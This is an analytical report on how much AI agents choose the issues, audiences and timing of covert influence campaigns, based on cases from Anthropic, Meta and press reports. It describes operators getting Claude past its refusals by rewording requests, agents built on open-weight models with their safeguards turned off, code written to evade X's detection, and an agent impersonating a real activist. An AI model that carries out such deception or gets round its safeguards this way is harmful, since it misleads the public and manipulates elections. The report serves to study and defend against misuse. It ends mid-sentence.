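# AI agents that choose the issues, audiences and timing of influence campaigns

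## What an influence operation decides, and who used to decide it

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a public believes or does while hiding who is behind it or that the participants are coordinating. Governments, political parties, exile movements and advertising firms hired by clients all run such operations, today usually through fake social media accounts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a typical case. Someone creates a hundred accounts that look like ordinary citizens of one country, and for a week all of them push the same political view. The party that sets up and runs the accounts is the operator. The sponsor, who pays for the operation or benefits from it, may be someone else.

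Many operations find a wedge issue, meaning a grievance or dispute that already divides a population, and exploit it to widen the division.

People used to decide which grievances an influence operation would press, with which audiences, and when. Software at most wrote or spread the text. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents (models connected to tools and memory, which pursue a goal over many steps without a prompt for each) began to take over some of these decisions. How much they took over varies considerably from case to case, and seeing it requires looking at each decision in an operation separately.

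### Six decisions

There are six of these: the goal, the issue, the audience, the timing, what each account does, and the text.

The goal is the change the sponsor wants, which need not be a change in what people believe. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce an interview with two Clemson University researchers by noting that Russia's operations now try to influence what people talk about, and seldom what they believe. The issue is the subject that serves the goal. The operators of an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, chose race, religion and royalty. The audience is the part of the population the operators want to reach. One person working alone in northern Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to make false news for rural supporters of the Awami League, a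 party out of power since 2024, and designed it for readers with limited literacy.

The timing of an influence operation can come down to a day. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, a video appeared with a false accusation against James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt links the video to Russia and considers it probably AI-generated. The date suggests that the timing was deliberate but doesn't prove it.

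An operation also decides what role each account plays. In one network of about seventy fake news sites that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts commented while posing as members of the public. The text, such as a headline, post or video script, comes last. The Bangladeshi operator wanted it "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to follow.

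The choices of issue, audience and timing are all selection decisions. An operation makes them after setting its goal and before writing its messages, and they draw on knowledge of the society it targets. The distinction between selecting and writing is old. *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the emperor Augustus as effective because his messages resonated, and as a pioneer because he could time and target them.

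### The Internet Research Agency, where people made all six

The best-documented case of people making these decisions by hand is the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans online before and after the 2016 presidential election. In February 2018 a grand jury indicted the company, two related firms and thirteen people in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*. The second volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* followed in October 2019. An indictment is an accusation, and many of the Senate report's details come from it, so the two documents are not independent. But the Senate report also drew on data from the social media companies and on press interviews with former employees, which fit the prosecutors'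 account.

The company had hundreds of employees, and by July 2016 more than eighty of them worked on the American desk. By that September the company was asking its funder for over $1.25 million a month for the wider project, which also had Russian and other foreign audiences.

Management set the goal. Prosecutors alleged that by May 2014 the strategy was to spread distrust "towards the candidates and the political system in general". Employees researched which issues to use. Two of them toured at least nine states in June 2014 under false pretences and returned with an intelligence report. Others tracked American political groups on social media, noting each group's size, how often it posted and how many people responded. The pages the staff then built closely matched American grievances over immigration ("Secured Borders"), race ("Blacktivist"), religion ("United Muslims of America" and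 "Army of Jesus") and region ("South United" and "Heart of Texas").

The Internet Research Agency focused on race far more than any other issue. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that over 66 percent of the agency's Facebook advertisements contained a term related to race, and that 96 percent of its YouTube content was about racial issues and police brutality. Staff also timed their writing to events. One former employee recalled having to write, whenever black Americans rioted, that the government's policy had failed and that things were getting worse.

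These pages argued against each other, which was consistent with the goal. On 12 November 2016, days after the election, the agency's staff had two rallies organised in New York, one to support the president-elect and one to reject him. Both rallies could be useful to someone who wanted discord, but the second would be no use to someone who wanted a candidate to win.

An American unknowingly helped the agency's staff choose their audience. In 2016, employees posing as Americans wrote to a member of a grassroots organisation based in Texas, who advised them to concentrate on "purple states like Colorado, Virginia & Florida", meaning states that either party might win. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, "purple states" then became a common phrase in the agency's instructions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018), reporting on a study by Oxford University and the network-analysis firm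 Graphika, described how the agency divided Americans into interest groups and how its activity peaked around debates and party conventions. To manage daily timing, the agency ran day and night shifts matched to American time zones and circulated a list of American holidays.

Managers made the remaining two decisions and passed them to staff as routine assignments. They issued guidance on which accounts should carry the main posts and which should only link to and repost them. Each day, writers got a list of opinions to promote and a stream of "technical tasks", each with a news item, some background and the conclusion a commenter should reach. Supervisors checked the results. In September 2016, one faulted the employee who ran "Secured Borders" for publishing too little criticism of Hillary Clinton.

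This work continued after the election. In October 2017, a manager quoted by WKBW, a television station in Buffalo, was still telling employees which news outlets not to cite to conservatives and which not to cite to liberals. The quotation comes from a second criminal case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* (2018). Excerpts in *#TrollTracker* (2018), by the Atlantic Council's disinformation research group DFRLab, include advice on posting hours ("LGBT groups are often active at night") and racist remarks about which readers could understand complicated phrases.

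So people, usually several, made the selection decisions and left memos, reviews and budgets behind. The agency is a good baseline for who decided what, but a poor guide to how well such decisions work. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the agency's Twitter activity in 2016, which found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of this to the cost of human labour and how slowly people can test and revise. They don't call the operation a failure, since spreading distrust was also among its aims.

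### Writing on request and acting on results

A language model by itself only returns text in answer to a prompt. If an operator asks for twenty angry comments about a fuel tax, the operator has already chosen the issue. The model makes the last of the six decisions and perhaps, through its choice of tone, a small part of the decision about audience.

An agent is the same sort of model inside a loop. The operator gives it a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, a set of accounts or a page of engagement figures. The model picks a step, the software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as new input. The model stores useful information in memory and picks the next step. If posts about the fuel tax draw no replies and posts about a school closure draw hundreds, the agent can make the next batch about the school without anyone instructing it to.

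The Internet Research Agency ran this loop too, using people. Its staff recorded likes, comments, reposts and changes in audience size, and supervisors sent back corrections. An agent changes where and how fast the correction happens. Schroeder and colleagues expect something well beyond a single loop, with many such agents working together in swarms.

*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) quotes Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, as warning that AI tools can help foreign actors plan operations and identify audiences. "Help" could describe a person asking for a list of likely audiences and picking one, or an agent making the list, picking an audience and posting.

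It also matters where the model runs. When people use a model through its developer's own service, the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, which newspapers often call "open-source", and run and modify it on their own machines. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds. The developer does not see what a downloaded copy is doing, and whoever holds the copy can remove its training to refuse harmful requests. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that operators in Iran, China and Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models and, in most cases, had turned off the safeguards.

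### Three degrees of delegation

Automating an influence operation is different from delegating its decisions. The Bangladeshi operator had a script that called Claude for fixed batches of fifteen headlines, three full stories and fifteen image prompts. The work was heavily automated, but a person had already chosen the party, the enemies and the audience, and the script could not change them. Delegation depends on who chose the issue, and the cases fall into three degrees of it.

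A person may choose the issue and leave only the execution to the AI. For example, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic gave Claude a topic and pro-Russian, anti-French talking points, and had it turn them into scripts and posts for a local radio station. Claude did a lot of work but made almost none of the selection decisions.

A person can also set a goal and let the agent choose the issue. The instruction might be to lower trust in a government, without specifying whether to do it through prices, religion or a local scandal. The person has still asked for a political effect, but may not know which issue the agent picked until the posts are up, and perhaps not even then. Some arrangements fall in between, such as when an operator fixes the issue but lets the agent choose the audience, or approves each plan before the agent acts on it. An outsider who sees only the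 posts often cannot tell which arrangement produced them, because the evidence is in the operator's instructions and the agent's logs.

An agent may also have a political effect that nobody asked for. Suppose a shop tells an agent to win followers, and the agent finds that arguments about immigration bring more replies than pictures of shoes, so it starts arguments. The public then sees divisive posts that no sponsor wanted. This is not an influence operation by the definition at the head of this section, because nobody organised an effort to change the public's views. Anthropic's definition also requires an "intent to deceive, distort, or covertly influence". *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* uses a broader definition, efforts to influence public debate or decisions that rely at least partly on covert activity, but "efforts" still implies that somebody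 is trying. The effect on readers could be much the same in all three degrees.

### How far an operation spreads

Investigators usually grade operations by reach, using the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020 when he was an investigator at Graphika. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sets out its six categories.

| Category | How far the operation has got |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
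| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media outside social media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

Anthropic put the network of seventy fake news sites in Category Two because nothing had spread beyond the operator's own sites and accounts. It put the Central African radio operation in Category Four.

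The scale is attractive because analysts can apply it at once, from public evidence, without measuring whether anyone's behaviour changed, as Brookings explains. For the same reason, a high category doesn't prove that an operation persuaded anyone. The Internet Research Agency got real Americans to attend rallies, which would seem to count as concrete action and so Category Six, but the research on its Twitter posts found no detectable shift in opinion. The scale also fits some operations badly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points to those that don't need wide exposure, such as accounts that patiently build relationships inside one community. Nor does the scale account for delegation, so an operation in which an agent chose every target gets the same grade as one run by eighty employees if the posts spread equally far.

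### Where defences have counted on a human choice

Investigators trying to establish, with a stated level of confidence, who ran an operation and for whom have treated the choice of target as a clue to the sponsor. Anthropic, for example, inferred from a fake-news network's heavy coverage of the conflict between Congo and Rwanda that the network's customers might have a stake there. Legal cases have depended on the state of mind of particular people. Prosecutors charged that the Internet Research Agency's staff "knowingly and intentionally" conspired, and The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) reports that American enforcement still proceeds case by case against foreign operatives. Developers' safeguards have relied on what users reveal when they plan a campaign and choose its targets, tasks that Anthropic's systems try to detect. A user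 who leaves the choice of target to the agent reveals less.

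## Operations run through Claude in 2025 and 2026

The most novel case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (23 April 2025) was a commercial service that sold influence campaigns to clients in several countries. The operator used one system to run more than a hundred accounts on X and Facebook. Claude wrote the accounts' comments and also decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts. Anthropic considered the second task the new part, and banned the operator.

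### The influence-for-hire network of 2025

Each account had a persona, an invented identity with its own political leanings. The Hacker News (2025), quoting Anthropic's researchers, reported that the operator kept these personas as structured records that software could read and update. Each record covered the persona's attributes, the account's past activity, and the themes it was meant to promote. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the records served as its memory. Claude could use them to keep a persona's opinions and tone consistent over time and across Facebook and X.

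The operator ran at least four campaigns this way. The accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. They talked about energy security to European audiences and cultural identity to Iranian ones. They also backed Albanian political figures, and supported development projects and politicians in Kenya. The operator kept a separate portfolio of narratives for each client, so the goal and the issue were already chosen when they reached Claude. Anthropic thought the narratives resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but did not confirm that a state was behind any of them.

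Claude picked the operation's audience by choosing whose posts to comment on and whose to ignore, although only from the posts that the system showed it. At the Internet Research Agency, paid staff had made these small choices all day under supervision.

Claude's part in the timing is harder to judge. Anthropic wrote that Claude decided "when" the accounts would comment, like or re-share, but the fuller description in the same report is about whether an account should react to a given post. Nothing in that description suggests that Claude waited for a news event or chose an hour of the day.

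The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, a figure that counts everyone they approached, whether or not the person answered. No post went viral. According to Anthropic, the operator wasn't aiming for that and wanted long-lasting accounts that expressed moderate views. The Hacker News reported that the accounts also had instructions to answer with humour or sarcasm when someone accused them of being bots. The clients seem to have been paying for sympathy towards a country or a politician, and there is little sign that the operation pushed wedge issues.

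### The Malaysian election platform

Anthropic's threat report of 10 September 2026 includes nine influence cases. Wedge issues were central to one of them, a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026) summarised the case the next day for readers in Turkey, where the company that allegedly sold the platform is based.

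The operators presented their product as a defensive tool against disinformation, but their documentation advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". They loaded it with census data, electoral data and millions of voter records. The platform used this data to profile voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies, and the operation targeted divisions over race, religion and royalty.

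The platform also managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, which inflated the likes and views of chosen targets. Each account behaved like an ordinary user for a period before the operators used it. The operators had Claude rewrite real Malaysian reporting several times, then published it under invented bylines on a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. The site also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets as if they were independent Malaysian journalism. The operators produced dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations.

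Anthropic is fairly specific about Claude's part in this:

- Claude built the system for targeting constituencies, using real electoral data.
- It engineered and ran the network of fake accounts, including the code that was supposed to keep X from detecting them.
- It rewrote the news articles and worked through successive versions of the dossiers.
- Through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, it built the dashboards on which the operators managed the accounts and tracked likes and views.

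This list does not include choosing race, religion and royalty as issues. Anthropic's sentence about these divisions has "the operation" as its subject, which could mean a person, the model or both. Elsewhere Anthropic writes that "the actors" used the platform to profile and target voters, so people probably made the choice. Anthropic also calls these the country's most sensitive fault lines, and a firm selling political operations in Malaysia would be unlikely to need a model to identify them.

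It is less clear who chose the audience. A system that covers every constituency has to treat some of them differently. A person may have written the rules for that, Claude may have proposed them while writing the code, or a model may have judged each constituency afresh. Koh (2026) described something close to the last possibility in *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic finds*, writing that the operators fed the data into Claude and built profiles from it. But Anthropic wrote that the operators loaded the data into a platform "built through Claude". If that wording is exact, Claude could have finished its work on targeting before anyone profiled a voter.

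The results look modest. Dashboard users could set how many artificial views each target should get, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account. For a senior official's account, the dashboard recorded figures in the millions, but these came from the operators' own software and Anthropic could not verify them. A YouTube channel linked to the operation had published one video. Anthropic put the platform in Category Two because it was active in several places but real communities had not picked up its material.

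The sponsor is unknown. A request for views on the prime minister's account doesn't show that he or his office knew about it. The operators also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, but Anthropic found no evidence that they got one. Haizan's *Laporan Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 11 September the regulator denied any involvement and said such activity was not part of its functions. The Istanbul company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval" the same day. According to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026), the company was checking whether someone previously associated with it had used its name, and planned to file a criminal complaint.

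Malaysian investigators have not been able to add much. In November the communications ministry told parliament that the regulator was seeking further information from Anthropic. *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (Tjekdet, 2026), which carried a news agency's account of that answer, noted that Anthropic had not said when the operation began or how long it lasted. *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026) reported that a deputy minister told parliament on 23 November that the inquiry had not progressed because Anthropic still hadn't replied. The public account of this case therefore still comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which presumably also holds the prompts that would show who first typed the words "race", "religion" and "royalty".

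### Kenya and Bangladesh

Anthropic states that the people behind a campaign in Kenya had "completely decided" its core messages before they used Claude.

A single operator asked Claude for posts in batches of exactly fifty that would look like spontaneous remarks from the public. Many of the posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 general election, and attacked two of its politicians, Rigathi Gachagua and the former president Uhuru Kenyatta. The operator supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags, and often draft posts that Claude was asked to make sound more human.

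The operator also used this template, word for word, to advertise retail brands. (The French agency behind the seventy fake news sites also did both political work and ordinary advertising.) An operator who can use one template for both a cabinet minister and a shop is getting little from the model besides volume. Anthropic put the campaign in Category One, the lowest, because the posts never spread beyond fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. Based on the campaign's tone and hashtags, Anthropic thinks it was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but has not identified the organisation responsible. A client may therefore have chosen the messages before the operator did.

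The Bangladeshi operator had also chosen the issue and the audience before the script ran. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about a hundred batches at the script's fixed batch size. The operator had tuned the program with emotionally charged topics. The stories accused rival parties, the interim government and student protest leaders of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule.

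Claude presumably invented the details of the three hundred events that never happened. This gave it more discretion than in Kenya, where it often polished drafts. But the script did not send results back to Claude, so the public's response could not affect what it wrote next.

The operation's timing was limited in the same way. Other software turned the stories into audio and video, and a second script queued the videos for YouTube a month or more ahead. The queue needed no attention, but if a riot had broken out or a minister had resigned, the next video would still have been one prepared weeks earlier. The Internet Research Agency, with its day and night shifts, could react within hours. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok and put the operation in Category Three. It found no proof that the Awami League had directed or paid for the work.

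### The Iranian exile network and its stored instructions

An operation by supporters of an Iranian opposition movement gave Claude more freedom. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exile group, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the people involved worked for the front's official media.

The staff shared an AI agent called Viktor, which ran on Claude. Each workspace on the platform had long-term memory files, which the staff added to over time. The files held lists of banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and advice on avoiding detection. One person loaded the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for colleagues to reuse. Because these instructions were in the files, the agent could keep producing material without a person directing each session.

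The operation chose its audience in unusual detail. It collected material from more than 500 social media channels and built profiles of people inside Iran, grouped by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. It also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological dossiers on dozens of people.

In the most invasive part of the operation, the staff had the agent impersonate a real activist on Telegram. They had Claude read roughly 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, told it in Persian that it was now him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware of the impersonation. The impersonation accounts also sent a made-up news headline to more than thirty people at once.

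In a conversation of this kind, an agent has to decide what to say next, which can include what subject to raise and when to press it. These are choices of issue and timing for an audience of one. It's unclear how many of them Claude made, because Anthropic doesn't say whether a person checked the replies before they went out.

People clearly made the larger choices. They chose the activist, and they chose the Iranian government and the monarchists around the Pahlavi family as opponents. The operation left the Mojahedin's name out of early posts on the network's Instagram accounts so that the posts would look like neutral news. A committee approved material, and reviewers passed it up to managers. The operation also replaced the slogan of the 2022 protests, "Woman, Life, Freedom", with the movement's own "Woman, Resistance, Freedom".

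Other groups also stored their instructions. Anthropic describes a general shift from individual prompts to memory files that persist between sessions. In another case, which Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, an operator maintained an AI persona called "Deadshot". A doctrine file gave the persona its mission, "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally", and Claude received the same mission in hundreds of sessions.

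In those sessions, a person had picked the target earlier and saved it in a file, so the short opening request alone could make it look as if the model had chosen it. An agent that works for weeks without new prompts may therefore still be making none of the selection decisions. Finding out requires reading what is in its memory and establishing who put it there.

As an instruction file grows, it becomes harder to tell who intended the agent's choices, because several people can each add a rule without anyone intending the combination. Anthropic notes that with a central set-up of this kind, the people producing content never had to coordinate or even know about one another. If an agent can write to its own memory, its guesses about what works can also become its later instructions. In the Iranian exile case, Anthropic mentions only people updating the files.

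### Who made each decision

The table gives the six decisions for the five cases, as far as Anthropic's two reports allow.

| Decision | Network for hire, 2025 | Malaysia | Kenya | Bangladesh | Iranian exiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Clients | Unclear: the operators or an unknown client | Operator or an unknown client | Operator | The movement's people |
| Issue | Clients and operator | Probably the operators | Operator or an unknown client | Operator | Staff, partly through stored doctrine |
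| Audience | Clients and operator chose the populations; Claude chose which posts to answer | Operators chose Malaysian voters; unclear who set the rules for each constituency | Operator | Operator | Staff, using profiles of individuals |
| Timing | Claude reacted to posts; no sign that it planned ahead | Unclear | Operator | Operator, through a fixed queue | Automated posting schedules; possibly the agent in live chats |
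| What each account does | Operator set the personas; Claude chose each action | Operators, through software Claude built | Operator | Operator | Staff |
| Text | Claude | Claude, often from existing articles | Claude, often from the operator's drafts | Claude | Claude, with human review |

In its September report, Anthropic says that people have kept control of target selection in hacking operations. The report's chapter on influence operations contains no such general finding, and the entries above are based only on what Anthropic reports about each case.

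In a contrasting example from that chapter, staff at three Iranian state-aligned institutions had Claude produce campaign plans, databases of targets and schemes for when to amplify posts. The purpose came from state doctrine, and the staff presumably decided what to accept. But an official who approves a draft plan without much thought at least partly lets the drafter choose, and Anthropic doesn't say how closely the institutions followed what Claude wrote.

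### Where Claude refused

Claude refused some of the requests in these operations. In the Malaysian case, it wholly or partly refused several times. It identified one of the dossiers as material for political defamation, and it objected to wording that openly suggested a psychological operation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and kept building the same capability. Anthropic adds that Claude's own research found nothing to corroborate the allegations in the dossiers, but the operators evidently made further versions anyway.

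The operator behind the pro-Russian radio campaign in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real individuals as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. When Claude objected to scoring the station's staff partly on their politics, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores.

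In the refusals that Anthropic describes in detail, Claude reacted to something visible in the request, such as an accusation against a real person or a phrase that revealed the purpose. An operator could often remove such a phrase without changing the purpose. None of these refusals concerned the choice of an issue or an audience. Requests for help with that choice would be harder to refuse because ordinary political parties also study census data and divide voters by constituency.

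Anthropic mentions no refusals in the Kenya or Bangladesh operations. In Kenya, fifty cheerful posts about electricity prices would have looked much like marketing. The lack of reported refusals is more puzzling for Bangladesh, because the script repeatedly prompted Claude to invent news about real parties. Either Claude complied every time, or it sometimes refused and Anthropic didn't report it.

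### What one company could see

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how common such operations are. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. It chose the 2025 cases because they clearly illustrated emerging trends, although it also called them representative of wider patterns.

Anthropic does not report that a model picked its own wedge issue in any of these five cases. The cases were chosen for their novelty, and one like that would surely have qualified, so its absence is some evidence that such delegation was uncommon among the operations Anthropic caught up to August 2026.

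But Anthropic could also miss cases where operators delegate decisions to software, because it often sees an operation while people are still building it and says its visibility ends once the operation goes live. It may know a good deal about the software that operators ordered, such as the Malaysian targeting system, but much less about what that software later decided.

Anthropic found most of these operations through its own monitoring, but it discovered the Kenyan one after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on its service. Some operators were probably never caught, and others would not appear in Anthropic's records because they ran open-weight models on their own machines. An operator who wanted an agent to choose the issue, and who knew that developers look for political targeting, would have had good reason to run an open-weight model too.

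## The agent networks reported in September 2026: Iran, China and an Israeli firm

On 18 September 2026, eight days after Anthropic's threat report, the New York Times published the investigation by Frenkel, Tan and Volz into operations that ran on Chinese open-weight models, where no developer could see them. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), a summary by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reported that operators had deployed hundreds of agents. The agents set up networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts about politics and current events, and coordinated what the accounts said. The campaigns were relatively crude, but US officials and researchers called this one of the first known cases in which agents powered by Chinese models carried out nearly the entire process of an influence campaign.

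The tasks the officials listed were opening accounts, posting and coordinating, all of which an agent can do after a person has picked the issue. If "nearly the entire process" also included choosing the issue, this would be a bigger step than anything Anthropic reported.

### Who said what

The evidence that people did very little comes mainly from US officials whom the Times did not name. Their account deserves some weight because they may have seen relevant intelligence, but outsiders cannot check it. Two people speak under their own names in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026): Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, and Maor Sellek, who co-founded IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company that ran one of the networks.

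| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Agents handled almost every stage with little human involvement | Unnamed US officials, and researchers |
| State-backed groups ran the Chinese and Iranian campaigns, and two private firms ran the Israeli ones | US intelligence agencies and security researchers |
| Campaigns led by agents will probably become more common | Crichton |
| IntelEye gave agents control of accounts for defensive research | Sellek |
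| The agents chose the issues | Nobody quoted in these accounts |

Crichton's comments are about agents in general. He told the Times that they can "blend in and look more like a human user". That would make a network harder to spot, but it doesn't show who chose the network's topics.

Press summaries of the investigation differ on how independent the agents were. Edelson's Hebrew report for the news site ynet, *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד* (2026), called the campaigns completely autonomous and said they no longer needed a human operator in the background. The Express Tribune reported "limited human involvement". According to The Jerusalem Post, the agents handled "every stage", from creating accounts to coordinating messages and framing. Israelinfo's Russian summary, *NYT: Китай, Иран и Израиль строят автономные армии ботов для сетевой пропаганды* (2026), described agents that generate content to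 order.

If that last description is right, somebody placed the order and so probably chose the issue, but one phrase in a second-hand summary is weak evidence. The other descriptions would fit either an operator who typed in a list of themes on the first day and then left the agents alone for months, or one who gave the agents only a goal.

Even less is public about the Chinese campaign. The summaries attribute it to a state-backed group and describe its platforms and general method, but not its themes or intended audience. Without knowing the issues, it is impossible to say much about who picked them.

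### IntelEye's ten thousand accounts

IntelEye is the most detailed case, largely because the company answered questions. It was founded by former employees of NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware. The Intercept (2024) reported that IntelEye launched in June 2023 and claims to search the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary browsers can't reach. The company's entry in Innovation Israel's directory of Israeli firms, *INTELEYE LTD*, records seven employees and lists governments, security bodies and law enforcement among its intended customers.

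Sellek told the Times that IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave autonomous agents control of them. The company built the agents on DeepSeek, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer of the same name. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The Jerusalem Post's figure of roughly 1,000 is therefore a better measure of what the agents could use than the Express Tribune's "thousands", which is closer to the number bought.

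At IntelEye, people bought the accounts before the agents started. The general description of the campaigns, in which agents open the accounts themselves, therefore does not fit every network in the investigation.

The agents commented on posts to increase engagement and joined discussions about the Israeli election due on 27 October. They published content for and against the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. If all seven employees had worked on the project, each would have been responsible for about 140 working accounts. The Internet Research Agency's American desk had more than eighty people, who did a broader range of work. The comparison is therefore rough, but it suggests why a small company would want to use agents.

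It is unclear who made the selection decisions at IntelEye. Someone may have told the agents to look for posts about the election, or only to join Israeli political discussions. With the broader instruction, the agents would have found the election on their own, because it was the main subject that autumn. The reason for the timing is also unclear, since a network active in the weeks before an election may have been scheduled for it or may just have been ready by then.

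### The company's explanation

"IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns," Sellek told the Times. He described the work with DeepSeek as defensive research meant to show how people could misuse models with insufficient safeguards and to improve detection of such misuse. He also said the agents' comments were not very successful.

Some of this is plausible. A firm that sells monitoring to governments has a reason to see an agent network from the inside, and it would learn things from live accounts that a closed test would not reveal. Sellek also volunteered the figure of 10,000 accounts, which someone trying to make the project look small probably would not do.

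Still, the explanation comes from the party with the strongest motive to offer one. The agents were posting among real people before a real election. A firm with governments as customers could use the same project as research, as a product demonstration, or as both. The project's lack of success doesn't show which it was, because a failed campaign and a modest experiment would leave similar comments behind, and Sellek is also the one who judged it a failure. Better evidence would be a research plan written beforehand, the instructions given to the agents, or findings that the company passed to the platforms, but Sellek's quoted statement mentions none of these.

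If the explanation is true, IntelEye's network does not meet the definition of an influence operation, because nobody was trying to change what Israelis believed. People who read the comments could not have known that.

### Why post for and against Netanyahu?

Posting on both sides could serve several aims, but it makes little sense for an operator who wants one candidate to win. The posts alone don't show which aim IntelEye had.

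An operator may want the quarrel itself, as the Internet Research Agency did with its two opposing rallies in New York. *Fake Israelis, real danger* (Feuer, 2026) describes other networks of fake profiles, from Iran, Russia and Qatar, that spread chaos and division among Israelis before the same election. Hostile states have an obvious interest in dividing Israelis, but a small Israeli company has none unless a client is paying for it.

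Researchers would have their own reasons to post in both directions, since it lets them compare how platforms and users respond to each and reduces the risk of helping one candidate. This fits Sellek's account well.

A company might also have a commercial reason to run accounts that argue for both camps. It could later offer them to a client from either camp, or use them to show prospective customers that its system can argue for both. No public evidence shows that IntelEye did this.

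Variety can also make fake accounts more believable. When Meta removed an earlier Iranian network in March 2026, it found political messages mixed with general news and nonpolitical posts. "These types of operations often try to build credibility first," Meta's David Agranovich told reporters, according to The Record. That network varied its subjects without arguing against itself, but a thousand accounts meant to resemble the Israeli public would look strange if they all agreed about Netanyahu.

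Perhaps nobody planned for the agents to support both camps. According to Sellek, their job was to leave comments that raised engagement. A model asked to write a fitting comment on a post may just agree with it, so agents that visited pages from both camps would produce comments for both. The important choice would then be which posts the agents saw, as in the influence-for-hire network of 2025, and a person or a simple search rule could have made that choice.

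Account histories would help to separate these explanations. If each account kept to one side for weeks, someone had probably assigned the positions, or an agent had stored them in its memory. If one account both praised and attacked Netanyahu on the same day, depending on whose post it was answering, it was probably just reacting. The published descriptions show that there was content on both sides, but not how it was divided among the accounts.

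A network's aim is easier to infer when it clearly favours one candidate. *לא רק דיפ־פייק* (Blizovsky, 2026), a Hebrew article for a science news site, describes more than a hundred fake Instagram profiles that the Israeli watchdog FakeReporter found before the election. They attacked the far-right politician Bezalel Smotrich and supported Itamar Ben Gvir, his rival for many of the same voters. Blizovsky points out, however, that consistent support for a candidate doesn't prove that the candidate or party ran the accounts.

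### What Meta meant by minimal human intervention

Meta had reported on automation a month before the Times did, in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026). The company wrote that every covert network it described had used generative AI in some identifiable form. The simplest use was for profile photographs, but some operators had built automated systems to make and distribute content. Meta considered this perhaps the most technically significant development it had seen.

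Meta wrote that such systems can "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention per unit of output". The Jerusalem Post quoted this sentence alongside the Times investigation but left out "per unit of output". The omission changes what the sentence implies about delegation, because a person who picks one theme and has software write 100,000 comments on it has intervened very little per comment but has still chosen the theme. By the same measure, the Bangladeshi operator's script would also involve minimal human intervention.

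"Adapt" also has a narrow meaning here. Meta's example is a commercial operation based in Israel, which connected its accounts to an AI service and had the model write comments to suit the posts they appeared under. The comments boosted the operation's main pages. The model chose the text of the comments, and perhaps where to post them, but Meta does not report that the model chose the subjects of those pages.

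The operation was large. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and about 248,000 accounts had followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. It targeted eight countries with different material:

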